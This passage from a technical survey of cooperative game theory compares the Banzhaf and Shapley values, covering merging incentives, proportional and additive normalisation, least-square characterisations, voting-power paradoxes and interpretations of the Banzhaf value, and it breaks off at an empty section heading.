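The case for the Banzhaf value is stronger when the list of players is arbitrary. Suppose two firms run a joint venture that needs both, and split the profit evenly. One of them then divides itself into two subsidiaries, each of them indispensable. Production hasn't changed, but the Shapley value raises that firm's share from 1/2 to 2/3, and the other firm has a reasonable complaint. Because the Banzhaf value is 2-efficient, it leaves the first firm at 1/2, which removes the incentive to split. But it cuts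 the other firm from 1/2 to 1/4, which is less than the 1/3 it keeps under the Shapley value. Answering the complaint would require leaving both firms at 1/2, and by the impossibility theorem, no efficient value that gives null players nothing can do this as a general rule.

When the players are people, it is less clear that a merger should make no difference. Harsanyi noticed in 1977 that bargainers who join forces can end up worse off. Under the Shapley value, for example, players 1 and 2 together receive 2/3 in the unanimity game, but only 1/2 if they merge. Besner reports Chae and Heidhues's explanation that the partners exchange several "rights to talk" for a single one. If each person has a separate claim, the loss looks unfair, since appointing a common negotiator does not turn two people into one. However, such partners would want to keep their 2/3, and the Banzhaf value gives them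 only 1/2 even before they merge.

The Banzhaf value's immunity to merging also holds only for pairs. Three players who merge all at once raise their joint Banzhaf payoff from 3/4 to 1 in the unanimity game and lower it from 3/2 to 1 in the majority game. Anyone who thinks fairness requires immunity to merging would need a reason to limit it to two players at a time. Extending it to groups of every size would include the group of all players. If a value gives a lone player the worth of the game, immunity for that group is equivalent to efficiency.

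A more limited principle about mergers is compatible with efficiency. Besner's theorem characterizes the Shapley value by efficiency and two axioms about disjointly productive players. Under the first, if one such player leaves, the other's payoff doesn't change. Under the second, if the two merge, nobody else's payoff changes. By efficiency, the merged player then receives the sum of the two old payoffs. This covers a firm that merges two departments with unrelated work, but not the two subsidiaries in the joint venture, because each is useless without the other.

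## Can the Banzhaf value be rescaled to add up, and what is lost?

Multiplying all Banzhaf values by the same factor, or adding the same amount to each, can make them sum to $v(N)$. Multiplication preserves the ratios between players' values, but it breaks additivity and the dummy player axiom, and in some games no factor works. Addition works in every game and preserves additivity, but it gives null players a positive or negative value. Both corrections lose the Banzhaf value's 2-efficiency.

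### Two ways to correct the total

Proportional normalisation multiplies every Banzhaf value by $v(N)$ divided by the Banzhaf total. Additive normalisation gives each player an equal share of the difference between $v(N)$ and the Banzhaf total, which is a surplus in some games and a deficit in others:

$$P_i(v)=\frac{v(N)}{\sum_{j\in N}Ba_j(v)}\,Ba_i(v),\qquad A_i(v)=Ba_i(v)+\frac1n\Bigl(v(N)-\sum_{j\in N}Ba_j(v)\Bigr).$$

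Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1996), in *The Least Square Prenucleolus and the Least Square Nucleolus*, credit the proportional normalisation to Dubey and Shapley and the additive one to Hammer and Holzman. For voting games, proportional normalisation goes back to Banzhaf. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) report in *A Priori Voting Power* that Banzhaf cared only about the ratio of one voter's power to another's, and that the "Banzhaf index" is each voter's Banzhaf value divided by the sum of all voters' Banzhaf values.

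Take a committee with voting weights 2, 1 and 1, in which a motion needs 3 votes. Player 1 needs the support of either of the others, so this is the glove market again:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Proportional normalisation | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Additive normalisation | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

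Proportional normalisation keeps player 1's payoff at three times player 2's. Additive normalisation keeps the difference between their payoffs at 1/2 but raises the ratio to four to one.

By Shapley's theorem, the Shapley value is the only efficient value that satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null player axiom, so any other efficient correction of the Banzhaf value must violate at least one of these three axioms. Proportional normalisation violates additivity, and additive normalisation violates the null player axiom.

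Both corrections also lose 2-efficiency, the property that merging two players leaves their joint payoff unchanged. So would any other correction that treats identical players alike, because in unanimity games efficiency and equal treatment force the Shapley payoffs, under which merging lowers the two players' joint payoff. Someone who chose the Banzhaf value for its 2-efficiency therefore has no reason to use a normalised version.

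### Null players under additive normalisation

Additive normalisation gives the Shapley value in every three-player game, but not in every four-player game, as three small games show. Players 1 to 3 play the unanimity game or the majority game, and player 4 adds either nothing or a stand-alone worth of 1. The first number in each cell is the payoff of each of players 1 to 3, and the second is player 4's payoff.

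| | Unanimity, player 4 null | Majority, player 4 null | Unanimity, player 4 adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 1/4; 0 | 1/2; 0 | 1/4; 1 |
| Proportional | 1/3; 0 | 1/3; 0 | 2/7; 8/7 |
| Additive | 5/16; 1/16 | 3/8; −1/8 | 5/16; 17/16 |
| Shapley value | 1/3; 0 | 1/3; 0 | 1/3; 1 |

In the first game, the Banzhaf total is 3/4, and each of the four players gets an equal share of the missing 1/4, including the null player, who contributes nothing. In the second game, the total is 3/2, so each player has to give back 1/8. The null player started with 0, so it ends up with −1/8, although it would get 0 by staying out of the game.

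Harsanyi dividends show how far this can go. In *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, Feys proves that every efficient, symmetric and linear value divides the dividends of each coalition size by some mixture of the Shapley value and equal division. Part of the dividend goes to the coalition's members in equal shares, and the rest goes to all players in equal shares. For additive normalisation, the part that goes to everybody is

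$$1-\frac{a}{2^{a-1}}$$

for a coalition of $a$ members, which is the part that the Banzhaf value leaves undistributed. It is zero for single players and pairs. In a three-player game the only larger coalition is the grand coalition, whose members are all the players, so nothing leaks to outsiders.

Suppose a project worth 1 requires ten specific players out of twenty, and the other ten contribute nothing. The Shapley value gives each of the ten contributors 0.1. Additive normalisation splits about 98% of the worth equally among all twenty players, and the contributors also keep their Banzhaf values of about 0.002. Each contributor therefore gets about 0.051, and each of the others about 0.049.

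### Additive normalisation as a least-squares rule

Ruiz and colleagues chose the efficient payoff vector whose excesses $v(S)-x(S)$ have the smallest variance, whereas the nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible. They called their solution the least square prenucleolus and proved that it is the additive normalisation of the Banzhaf value.

Under any efficient payoff vector, a coalition and its complement together receive $v(N)$, so the sum of all excesses is the same for every such vector. Minimising the variance is therefore equivalent to minimising the sum of the squares $(v(S)-x(S))^2$. At the minimum, a small transfer between players $i$ and $j$ cannot reduce the sum of squares, so the coalitions containing $i$ have the same total excess as the coalitions containing $j$.

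Let $a_i$ be the sum of the worths of all coalitions containing $i$. The payoffs of these coalitions add up to $2^{n-2}(x_i+v(N))$, because player $i$ belongs to all $2^{n-1}$ of them and every other player belongs to half. Equal total excesses then require

$$x_i-x_j=\frac{a_i-a_j}{2^{n-2}}.$$

The Banzhaf values of $i$ and $j$ differ by the same amount, so the solution is the Banzhaf value plus a constant, and efficiency determines the constant.

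In the committee with weights 2, 1 and 1, the squared excesses sum to 0.667 under additive normalisation and 0.68 under proportional normalisation. At the core allocation, which gives everything to player 1, they sum to 1.

This gives additive normalisation a justification that doesn't depend on the Banzhaf value, but it relies on weighting all coalitions equally. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) describes a wider family of least-square values, in which the squared errors can have different weights. The Shapley value is the member of this family that gives a coalition of $s$ players the weight $(s-1)!\,(n-s-1)!$. With three players, all coalitions smaller than $N$ then have the weight 1, which also shows why additive normalisation and the Shapley value agree. With four players, single players and triples have the weight 2 and pairs have the weight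 1. Choosing between the two rules therefore means choosing the weights, and the least-squares method does not determine which weights are right.

Ruiz and colleagues also show that their rule is the only value that satisfies efficiency, linearity, projection (additive games are left unchanged) and a monotonicity condition. Under this condition, a player receives at least as much as another if their average marginal contribution to the coalitions containing neither player is higher. The Banzhaf value satisfies all of these axioms except efficiency. The Shapley value fails only the monotonicity condition, because it gives intermediate coalition sizes less weight than this average does. But the condition does not restrict how much a player with an average of zero receives, so it allows payments to null players.

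Ruiz and colleagues defined a second rule, the least square nucleolus, to prevent payoffs below a player's stand-alone worth. It minimises the same variance, but only over imputations. Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and Fiestras-Janeiro (2014), in *The Least Square Nucleolus is a Normalized Banzhaf Value*, show that this rule is a truncated version of additive normalisation. If stand-alone worths are zero and an equal deduction would make somebody's payoff negative, each player loses the same amount or their whole Banzhaf value, whichever is smaller. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues took the idea from a bankruptcy rule under which creditors lose equal amounts, except that none loses more than their claim.

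In the majority game with a null player, the deduction is 1/6 for each of the three voters and 0 for the null player, which gives the Shapley payoffs. Truncation can also reduce a positive payoff to zero. In a five-player example from the paper, additive normalisation gives the two weakest players −0.0425 and 0.0075. Raising the first to zero requires a larger deduction from the others, which takes the second to zero. The truncated rule is no longer linear, and it still gives null players a share in games with a surplus, such as 1/16 for the null player in the unanimity game.

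### One scale factor for the whole game

Proportional normalisation gives null players 0, but it can give other dummy players more or less than they earn alone. In the last column of the table above, three partners need each other to produce 1, and a fourth player has a separate income of 1. The grand coalition is worth 2 and the Banzhaf total is 7/4, so the scale factor is 8/7. The fourth player therefore receives 8/7, despite earning only 1 and having no effect on what the partners produce. The extra 1/7 comes from the partners, who share 6/7 instead of 1.

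The size of the transfer depends on the fourth player's stand-alone worth, $w$. Proportional normalisation gives this player $w/(4w+3)$ more than $w$, taken from the partners. The extra amount is 0 for a null player and rises towards 1/4 as $w$ grows.

The example also shows that additivity fails. Normalising the two parts separately gives each partner 1/3 from their project and the fourth player 1 from the separate income. Normalising the combined game gives each partner 2/7 and the fourth player 8/7, because the factor that corrects the shortfall in the partners' project also multiplies the separate income, which needed no correction. Additive normalisation also misallocates in this game, giving the fourth player 17/16, but the extra 1/16 equals the null player's payment and does not change with $w$.

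For some games, no scale factor makes the Banzhaf values add up to the worth of the full coalition. Suppose three players are worth 0 alone, −1 in any pair and 1 all together. Each player adds 0 to the empty coalition, −1 to each of the other two players alone and 2 to the pair they form. These four contributions average 0, so every Banzhaf value is 0 and no multiple of them sums to 1. Additive normalisation gives each player 1/3.

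A negative scale factor can be worse than having no scale factor, because it reverses the order of the players. For example, suppose that single players again have worth 0 and the grand coalition has worth 1, but the pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ have worth −2 and the pair $\{2,3\}$ has worth −1. The Banzhaf values are −1/2 for player 1 and 0 for the other two, so the scale factor is −2. Rescaling gives the whole worth of 1 to player 1, who has the lowest Banzhaf value, whereas additive normalisation gives player 1 nothing and the others 1/2 each.

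These last two problems with proportional normalisation cannot arise in games where adding players never lowers a coalition's worth and $v(N)$ is positive, because no Banzhaf value is then negative and at least one is positive. All the usual voting games belong to this class.

### Axioms for the normalised value

The proportionally normalized Banzhaf value fails some axioms that the Banzhaf value satisfies, so it needs its own characterization. Van der Laan and van den Brink (1998) gave one using new axioms in *Axiomatizations of the normalized Banzhaf value and the Shapley value*, and characterized the Shapley value by similar axioms. Their companion paper, *The Normalized Banzhaf Value and the Banzhaf Share Function* (1998), uses share functions, which give each player a fraction of the total and make the similarity between the normalized Banzhaf and Shapley values easy to see.

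A player's Banzhaf share is the player's Banzhaf value divided by the Banzhaf total, which is the sum of all players' Banzhaf values. When two games are added, their Banzhaf values and Banzhaf totals add too. A player's share in the combined game is therefore the average of the player's shares in the two games, weighted by the games' Banzhaf totals. Shapley shares follow the same rule, except that the weights are the worths of the two grand coalitions.

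In the example with the separate income, the fourth player's share is 0 in the partners' project and 1 in the other game. The Shapley value weights the two games equally, so the player's share in the combined game is 1/2 and the payoff is 1. The rescaled Banzhaf value weights them by their Banzhaf totals, 3/4 and 1, so the share is 4/7 and the payoff is 8/7.

The averaging rule can replace additivity in a version of Shapley's theorem. Suppose that shares sum to 1, null players get 0 and identical players get equal shares. Each member of $T$ must then get $1/|T|$ in the unanimity game on $T$. The averaging rule extends this to every game in which adding players never lowers a coalition's worth, except the game in which every worth is 0. If some dividends are negative, their terms can be moved to the other side of the equation, so that every unanimity game in it has a positive coefficient.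 One set of averaging weights gives the Shapley value, and the other gives the normalised Banzhaf value.

The two characterizations differ only in the weight they give each component game. The Shapley weight is the amount the players have to divide in that game. The Banzhaf weight is the expected number of pivotal players if the component is a voting game, and it is hard to see why this number should set the weight when the players are dividing money.

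### Paradoxes of the normalised voting index

Rescaling also changes how the Banzhaf value responds when voters gain or lose votes. In *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (1995) described how a voter's power, as measured by the rescaled value (the Banzhaf index), can fall when the voter takes over another voter's votes (the bloc paradox) or rise when the voter gives votes away (the donation paradox). They concluded that these paradoxes seriously undermine the index, whereas the Shapley-Shubik index is immune to both.

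Suppose a motion needs 11 votes and seven voters have weights 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The largest voter annexes one of the small ones, and the weights become 7, 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1. For a donation, suppose a motion needs 8 votes and the weights are 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The largest voter gives one vote to the second largest, and the weights become 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. The table follows the largest voter of each committee:

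| | Banzhaf value | Banzhaf index | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the annexation | 33/64 ≈ 0.516 | 33/69 ≈ 0.478 | 11/21 ≈ 0.524 |
| After the annexation | 17/32 ≈ 0.531 | 17/36 ≈ 0.472 | 8/15 ≈ 0.533 |
| Before the donation | 9/16 ≈ 0.563 | 9/19 ≈ 0.474 | 11/20 = 0.55 |
| After the donation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Banzhaf value and the Shapley value move in the expected direction in both cases, but the index does not. After the annexation, each remaining small voter's Banzhaf value doubles from 1/64 to 1/32, which raises the total enough to lower the largest voter's share. After the donation, the two large voters can win together and no other voter affects the outcome, so the small voters' Banzhaf values fall to zero and the donor's share rises.

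Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) prove in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes* that the unscaled Banzhaf value never displays either paradox. For blocs, this also follows from 2-efficiency, since a bloc's value is the sum of its two members' values, and neither is negative. In the example, the bloc's value is $33/64+1/64=17/32$.

A player who donates weight to another can lose pivotal positions but never gain any. The donor is pivotal in a coalition that wins with the donor and loses without. If such a coalition contains the recipient, the donation leaves its total weight unchanged but increases the combined weight of the other members, so they may now win without the donor. If it does not contain the recipient, the donation reduces its total weight, so it may no longer win.

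One defense of the index is that it measures only relative power. *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels* (2022) makes this argument about a related paradox, in which two voters gain power by refusing to vote together. A voter's share can rise because the other voters lose more power, so such a rise need not count against an index that measures shares.

This is a reasonable defence of the index as a description. It does not help someone who rescaled the Banzhaf value to divide money, because a voter could then increase their payment from 9/19 to 1/2 of the prize by giving a vote away. Machover later withdrew part of the original criticism in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, which counts the 1995 paper among those that confused influence over a decision with a share in a prize.

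Even as a description, the index is reliable only for comparing voters under the same rule. Felsenthal and Machover's later paper gives an example from the Council of Ministers of the European Community. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, all ten existing members lost power as measured by the Banzhaf value. Ireland lost much less than most of the others, so its index rose, which would suggest that enlargement had made Ireland more powerful.

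### Equal or proportional sharing of the surplus

The choice between the two corrections arises for any inefficient value. Funaki and colleagues therefore study efficient extension operators, rules that turn every value $f$ into an efficient one. Their two main examples are equal surplus sharing, which changes each player's payoff by the same amount, and proportional sharing, which scales the payoffs. When $f$ is the Banzhaf value, these are additive and proportional normalisation.

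They require two things of any operator:

- Equal treatment: if $f$ gives two players the same payoff in every game, the corrected value must do so too.
- Equality for equal surplus: if two values give a player the same payoff in some game and have the same total there, that player's corrected payoff in the game must be the same under both.

A third axiom applies when a player's payoff under a value $f$ is the same in two games. One version requires the player's corrected payoff to be the same in both games if the difference between $v(N)$ and the total of $f$ is also the same. The other version uses the ratio of $v(N)$ to the total instead of the difference. Funaki and colleagues prove that the three axioms lead to equal surplus sharing with the difference version and to proportional sharing with the ratio version.

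The proof for differences replaces the actual problem with one in which all players are identical. In the committee with weights 2, 1 and 1, player 1 has a Banzhaf value of 3/4 and the surplus is −1/4. By the second and third axioms, player 1's corrected payoff can depend only on these two numbers. Both numbers are the same for player 1 under a value that gives every player 3/4 in every game, applied to a three-player game whose grand coalition is worth 2, because the payoffs there sum to 9/4. Equal treatment and efficiency give each player a corrected payoff of 2/3 in this game, so player 1 must also receive 2/3 in the committee.

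With ratios, the grand coalition of the comparison game must be worth 9/5, because $v(N)$ is 4/5 of the Banzhaf total in the committee. Dividing 9/5 equally gives each player 3/5, the proportional payoff.

The theorem shows where the two methods differ, but it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Someone who cannot decide between equal and proportional sharing is unlikely to find it easier to decide whether differences or ratios matter. Without the third axiom, many other operators satisfy the other axioms, including every mixture of the two methods, as Funaki and colleagues point out. The proof also requires the operator to apply to values that nobody would propose, such as the one that gives every player 3/4 in every game.

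The result for proportional sharing does not cover the Banzhaf value as it stands. It applies only to games in which the players' stand-alone worths have a positive sum, and only to values whose payoffs have a positive total in every such game. The Banzhaf value fails the second condition. For example, if three players are worth 1 each alone, each pair is worth 0 and all three together are worth 1, every player's Banzhaf value is 0. The committee fails the first condition because no member can win alone, so the calculation with 9/5 illustrates the method but does not apply the theorem. The result for equal surplus sharing has no such restrictions.

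Funaki and colleagues also ask which fairness properties the correction preserves. In games on a communication network, Roger Myerson's fairness axiom requires that cutting the link between two players change both their payoffs by the same amount. The Myerson value, the Shapley value of the network game, satisfies this axiom, but its payoffs may not sum to $v(N)$ if the network is disconnected. Adding the same amount to every payoff preserves fairness because it leaves the difference between any two players' payoffs unchanged. Proportional sharing changes these differences and can violate the axiom.

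They prove that equal surplus sharing is the only operator that preserves fairness and satisfies two further conditions. The first is a weaker form of equality for equal surplus. The second requires the average correction per player to be the same in every connected part of the network. This second condition already comes close to requiring an equal correction, since it leaves open only how the correction is divided within each part.

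## What does the Banzhaf value measure if nothing is being divided?

In a voting game, a player's Banzhaf value is the probability of casting a decisive vote, and these probabilities need not sum to 1. Game theorists have also interpreted the value as the worth of a role to someone wary of bargaining, as a slope in a linear approximation to $v$, and as a share of a total other than $v(N)$. The voting interpretation is the most secure because it needs only an assumption about how people vote. The others explain where the Banzhaf total comes from, but they are reasons to prefer the Banzhaf value only for someone who already accepts its weights.

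### The chance of being decisive

A voter's Banzhaf value is the probability that their vote decides the outcome when everybody votes by tossing a fair coin. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) point out in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* that Lionel Penrose published a measure equal to half this probability in 1946, nineteen years before Banzhaf. Penrose worked purely with probabilities and did not mention game theory.

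Penrose's half has a meaning of its own. A decisive voter is always on the winning side, and any other voter is on it half the time. The probability of being on the winning side is therefore

$$Ba_i+\tfrac12(1-Ba_i)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12Ba_i,$$

so Penrose's number is the advantage over a voter who has no influence at all. With three members, the probability is 3/4 under majority rule and 5/8 under unanimity. Laruelle and Valenciano, in *Voting power: notes for a revision of the paradigm*, argue that voters care more about this chance of success than about being decisive, at least in committees that can only accept or reject proposals from outside.

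Several voters can be decisive at once. When a committee of three splits two to one under majority rule, for example, both members of the majority are decisive. Felsenthal and Machover therefore warn against treating the sum of the Banzhaf values as a group's total influence. For this committee the sum is 3/2, while the probability that at least one voter is decisive is 3/4.

Felsenthal and Machover's main example is the European Union's Council of Ministers, which then had 15 members. If four Mediterranean governments voted as a bloc, the bloc's unscaled Banzhaf value would be 0.355, compared with 0.325 for the sum of their separate values. Their combined share of the Banzhaf total would nevertheless fall from 0.322 to 0.247, because the bloc would also make the other governments more influential. Critics of power indices had argued from the smaller share that the four would be foolish to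 form the bloc. Felsenthal and Machover think that the prospective partners would care mainly about the bloc's own influence. Each government would also want to know how much say it would have inside the bloc, which neither pair of numbers measures.

The fair coins represent complete ignorance about the voters. In many parliaments we know more, for example that two parties refuse to work together. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) gives each coalition a level of cohesion. In the simplest version, the probability that a player ends up in a coalition is proportional to that coalition's level, so equal levels give the Banzhaf value.

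Suppose players 1 and 2 in the three-player majority game never join the same coalition, and all other coalitions are equally cohesive. Player 3 is then equally likely to be alone, with player 1 or with player 2, and is decisive in two of these three cases, so its power is 2/3. Players 1 and 2 are each equally likely to be alone or with player 3, so each has a power of 1/2. The total is now 5/3, so better information about the voters changes their chances of being decisive but does not make those chances add up to a fixed sum.

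### Influence and prizes

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two meanings of "voting power". I-power (I for influence) is a voter's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. P-power (P for prize) is a voter's expected share of a prize that goes to the winning side.

A vote on air pollution involves I-power. The law will affect everybody, however they voted, and members can vote on its merits without making deals. The voting rule alone determines how often a member will be decisive. Forming a government involves P-power, because the parties have to bargain over how to divide the ministries, and a party's share depends on which coalition it joins.

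Only P-power has a fixed total. The winners have one prize to divide, so all the voters' expected shares must sum to 1, and one voter can expect more only if another expects less. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that P-power is always relative, while I-power is an absolute quantity from which one can compute relative shares. They assign the Banzhaf value to I-power and the Shapley-Shubik index to P-power. Efficiency is therefore part of what P-power means, and the Banzhaf value's failure to satisfy it is not a defect in a measure of influence.

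Laruelle and Valenciano similarly distinguish two types of committee. A "take-it-or-leave-it" committee votes on proposals that it can't change, and a "bargaining" committee adjusts each proposal in search of unanimous agreement. They add that the same committee often does both, so we can't choose a measure just by knowing which institution is involved. For example, a parliament may vote on a treaty and also negotiate a budget.

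### Can influence have a fixed total?

Felsenthal and Machover also believe that every serious attempt to measure I-power leads to the Banzhaf value or a generalisation of it. The Shapley-Shubik index is usually explained with a story in which voters join a coalition in random order until it wins. Felsenthal and Machover dismiss this story, noting that Shapley and Shubik themselves called it "just a convenient conceptual device", and think only axioms can justify the index.

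In a better story, however, nobody receives a prize. The members vote yes or no one after another in a random order, and at some point a vote settles the result regardless of the votes that follow. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, prove that a member's probability of casting this vote equals their Shapley value if and only if the votes are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a pattern of votes depends only on how many members vote yes. Exchangeable votes may be correlated, or they may be independent fair coin flips.

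In the earlier example, the committee members have voting weights 2, 1 and 1, and a motion needs 3 votes. Now each member votes by tossing a fair coin. Player 1 has a veto but needs the support of one other member to pass a motion.

- If player 1 votes first, a no settles the result and a yes leaves it open, so the probability of settling it is 1/2.
- If player 1 votes second, the result stays open only when the previous member has voted no and player 1 votes yes. The probability of settling it is 3/4.
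- If player 1 votes last, the result is still open unless both of the others have voted no, which again gives 3/4.

The average is 2/3, player 1's Shapley value. The Banzhaf value is 3/4, although the coins are the same. Exactly one vote in each roll call settles the result, so the players' probabilities of settling it sum to 1. The total can therefore be fixed without a prize to divide, as long as influence is defined so that exactly one person has it each time.

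The weakness of this story is that it relies on voters being in an order. Haimanko (2025) observes in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* that if the vote is secret or simultaneous, it is unclear what it means to be pivotal in an order. Haimanko therefore looks for a basis for the index that involves neither an order nor an assumption about the total.

The central idea is to make one member inactive. Let $v_{-j}$ be the game in which player $j$'s support no longer counts, so that $v_{-j}(S)=v(S\setminus\{j\})$. If no player has a veto, the others can still pass motions without $j$, and $v_{-j}$ is again a voting game. Haimanko asks that a player's power in $v$ equal the average of that player's power in the games with one member inactive:

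$$\varphi_i(v)=\frac1n\sum_{j\in N}\varphi_i(v_{-j}).$$

Here $N$ contains only players who matter in $v$. In the majority game, making one member inactive leaves the other two in a unanimity game, where each has a power of 1/2. Each player is inactive in one of the three cases, so a player's average power is $\tfrac13(0+\tfrac12+\tfrac12)=\tfrac13$. This is the Shapley value, whereas the Banzhaf value is 1/2.

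Haimanko proves, without assuming efficiency or symmetry, that the Shapley-Shubik index is the only index that satisfies this condition together with the transfer and dummy player axioms. For each set of players and each player in it, the condition only has to hold in one game that has no veto player and in which the dividend of the whole set is not zero.

The proof starts with dictators, who have power 1 by the dummy player axiom. In a two-player game where either player can pass a motion alone, making one inactive turns the other into a dictator, so each player's average is 1/2. The dividends of this game are 1, 1 and −1, and by the transfer axiom, a player's power is the sum of their powers in the corresponding unanimity games, weighted by the dividends. If $x$ is player 1's power in the two-player unanimity game, then $1-x=\tfrac12$, so $x=\tfrac12$. In the three-player majority game,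 the average of 1/3 must equal $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-2y$, where $y$ is player 1's power in the three-player unanimity game, so $y=\tfrac13$. Larger games follow in the same way, and the condition on the dividend keeps the unknown power in the equation.

Haimanko derives the fixed total instead of assuming it, but it follows quickly from the averaging condition. If the equation holds for every player in a game, adding up the equations shows that total power in the game is the average of the totals in the smaller games. Since the total is 1 in a dictator's game, it is also 1 in the larger games.

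A supporter of the Banzhaf value has good reasons to reject the condition. The average includes the case in which player $i$ is inactive and has no power, and it is not obvious why this should count against $i$'s influence when everybody is active. An inactive member is also equivalent to one who always votes no. The coin-toss model instead averages $i$'s influence when $j$ is certain to vote no and its influence when $j$ is certain to vote yes. In the majority game both numbers are 1/2, and so is the Banzhaf value.

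### What a role is worth

Alvin Roth's interpretation applies to all games, including those about money. He considers a person who can choose which role to play in which game, and asks what sure payment that person would find as good as a given role. The answer depends on how the person feels about two kinds of risk. Ordinary risk comes from lotteries with known chances, while strategic risk comes from not knowing how bargaining with the other players will turn out. In *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, Roth (1977) proves that the payment equals the role's Shapley value if and only if the person is neutral to both kinds.

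Neutrality to ordinary risk makes the worth additive. A person who is neutral in this sense doesn't care whether a coin decides which of two games to play or everyone plays the single game whose worths are the averages of the two. It is then enough to know what the person would accept in place of a role in a unanimity game with $r$ indispensable players. Call this amount $f(r)$, with $f(1)=1$. If a role that contributes nothing is worth 0, then a role in any game $v$ is worth

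$$\sum_{T\ni i}f(|T|)\,\Delta_v(T).$$

Someone who is neutral to strategic risk has $f(r)=1/r$, the payoff from an equal split, and values roles by the Shapley value. Someone with $f(r)=1/2^{r-1}$ values them by the Banzhaf value. Both would accept 1/2 when bargaining with one partner, but with two partners the first would accept 1/3 and the second 1/4. With nine partners, the amounts are 0.1 and about 0.002. The Banzhaf value therefore reflects the preferences of someone for whom each additional indispensable partner halves the worth of the role, as if winning the whole prize required every partner to toss a coin and get heads.

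On this view the values have no total to add up to, because they are one person's assessments of several roles, only one of which that person can play. Dubey and colleagues cite Roth's work among the reasons for studying values that are not efficient. Roth extends the approach in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining* (1978) to bargaining games in which players cannot transfer payoff, and finds that attitudes to strategic risk determine the worth of a role there too.

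Aversion to strategic risk is a natural explanation for the shortfall in unanimity games. If three people with Banzhaf preferences hold the three roles, a buyer could buy the roles for 1/4 each, paying 3/4 in total, and collect 1. The three would give up the remaining 1/4 to avoid bargaining, and the buyer would keep it as profit, much as an insurer does.

The account is less convincing for majority rule, where the Banzhaf value makes a role worth 1/2, more than an equal share. This follows from the same aversion. The three unanimity games on pairs of players, added together, equal the majority game plus two copies of the three-player unanimity game. Player 1 belongs to two of the pairs, so player 1's roles in the three pair games are worth $\tfrac12+\tfrac12+0=1$. Additivity then requires

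$$(\text{worth of a majority role})+2f(3)=1.$$

The less a person values a role in a three-way negotiation, the more that person must value a role under majority rule. A majority role is worth 1/3 if $f(3)=1/3$, 1/2 if $f(3)=1/4$, and 1 if $f(3)=0$. Preferring majority rule is reasonable, because a player can do without any particular partner. But 1/2 is what a player would get if certain of a place in the winning pair and an equal split of the prize. In an assembly of 101 members, people with these preferences would together pay about 8 for their roles in a contest over a prize of 1. Any one of them might win more than they paid, but the group would lose about 7.

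In Roth's framework, the Banzhaf value can therefore coherently describe somebody's preferences. The framework gives no reason to hold those preferences, and many other choices of $f$ are equally possible.

### The slope of a linear approximation

A value also appears when one tries to replace a complicated game by a simple formula. Suppose we want to predict the worth of a coalition by giving each player a fixed number of points $a_i$, adding up the points of the members and adding a constant $a_0$. The standard way to choose the numbers is to minimise the sum of the squared errors over all $2^n$ coalitions:

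$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Bigl(v(S)-a_0-\sum_{i\in S}a_i\Bigr)^2.$$

Hammer and Holzman, in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992), prove that the best $a_i$ is player $i$'s Banzhaf value. At the minimum, a small change in $a_0$ cannot reduce the total squared error, so the errors average zero over all coalitions. The same is true of a small change in $a_i$, which affects only coalitions that contain $i$, so the errors average zero over those coalitions and hence also over the rest. The average worth of the coalitions with $i$, minus the average worth of those without $i$, is therefore the same for the formula as for the game. For the formula this difference is $a_i$, because every other player belongs to half of the coalitions in each group. For the game it is the average of $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ over all coalitions $S$ without $i$, which is the Banzhaf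 value.

The constant is easy to overlook, but it explains the total. In the unanimity game $u_T$ with $t$ members, Hammer and Holzman obtain

$$a_0=-\frac{t-1}{2^t},\qquad a_i=\frac1{2^{t-1}}\ \text{ for } i\in T.$$

For three players the constant is −1/4, and by adding up dividends one finds that it is also −1/4 in the majority game. The two approximations look like this:

| Players in the coalition | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
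|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: worth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unanimity: approximation | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Majority: worth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority: approximation | −1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 |

The Banzhaf total is the rise in the approximation from the empty coalition to the grand coalition, which is 3/4 under unanimity and 3/2 under majority rule. It would equal $v(N)$ if the approximation were exact at both coalitions, but a least-squares line need not pass through any particular point. Forcing it to be exact at both gives the additive normalisation.

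Engineers knew these numbers before Banzhaf wrote about voting. Hammer and Holzman trace the formula for the coefficients to a 1961 paper by R. P. Coleman on switching circuit design. In 1965 Kaplan and Winder identified the coefficients with what circuit theorists already called "Chow parameters".

The slopes are more informative when the approximation fits better. It accounts for 75% of the variance in worth across the eight coalitions of the majority game, but only 43% in the unanimity game. For a unanimity game with $n$ players, the share is $n/(2^n-1)$, or about 1% for ten players. Each of the ten has a slope of 1/512, but the approximation misses nearly all the variation in worth, because only the coalition of all ten has any worth.

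Hammer and Holzman present their theorem as a new justification for preferring the Banzhaf index to other power indices. It supports that preference only if errors on all coalitions matter equally. Other weights lead to other values, including the Shapley value, which is one of the least-square values, and the weighted versions of the Banzhaf value that Marichal and Mathonet (2010) mention. Equal weights are the right choice for someone who wants to predict the worth of a coalition formed by fair coin tosses. The voting model also assumes that coalitions form this way, but here they can have any worth.

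### A share of a different total

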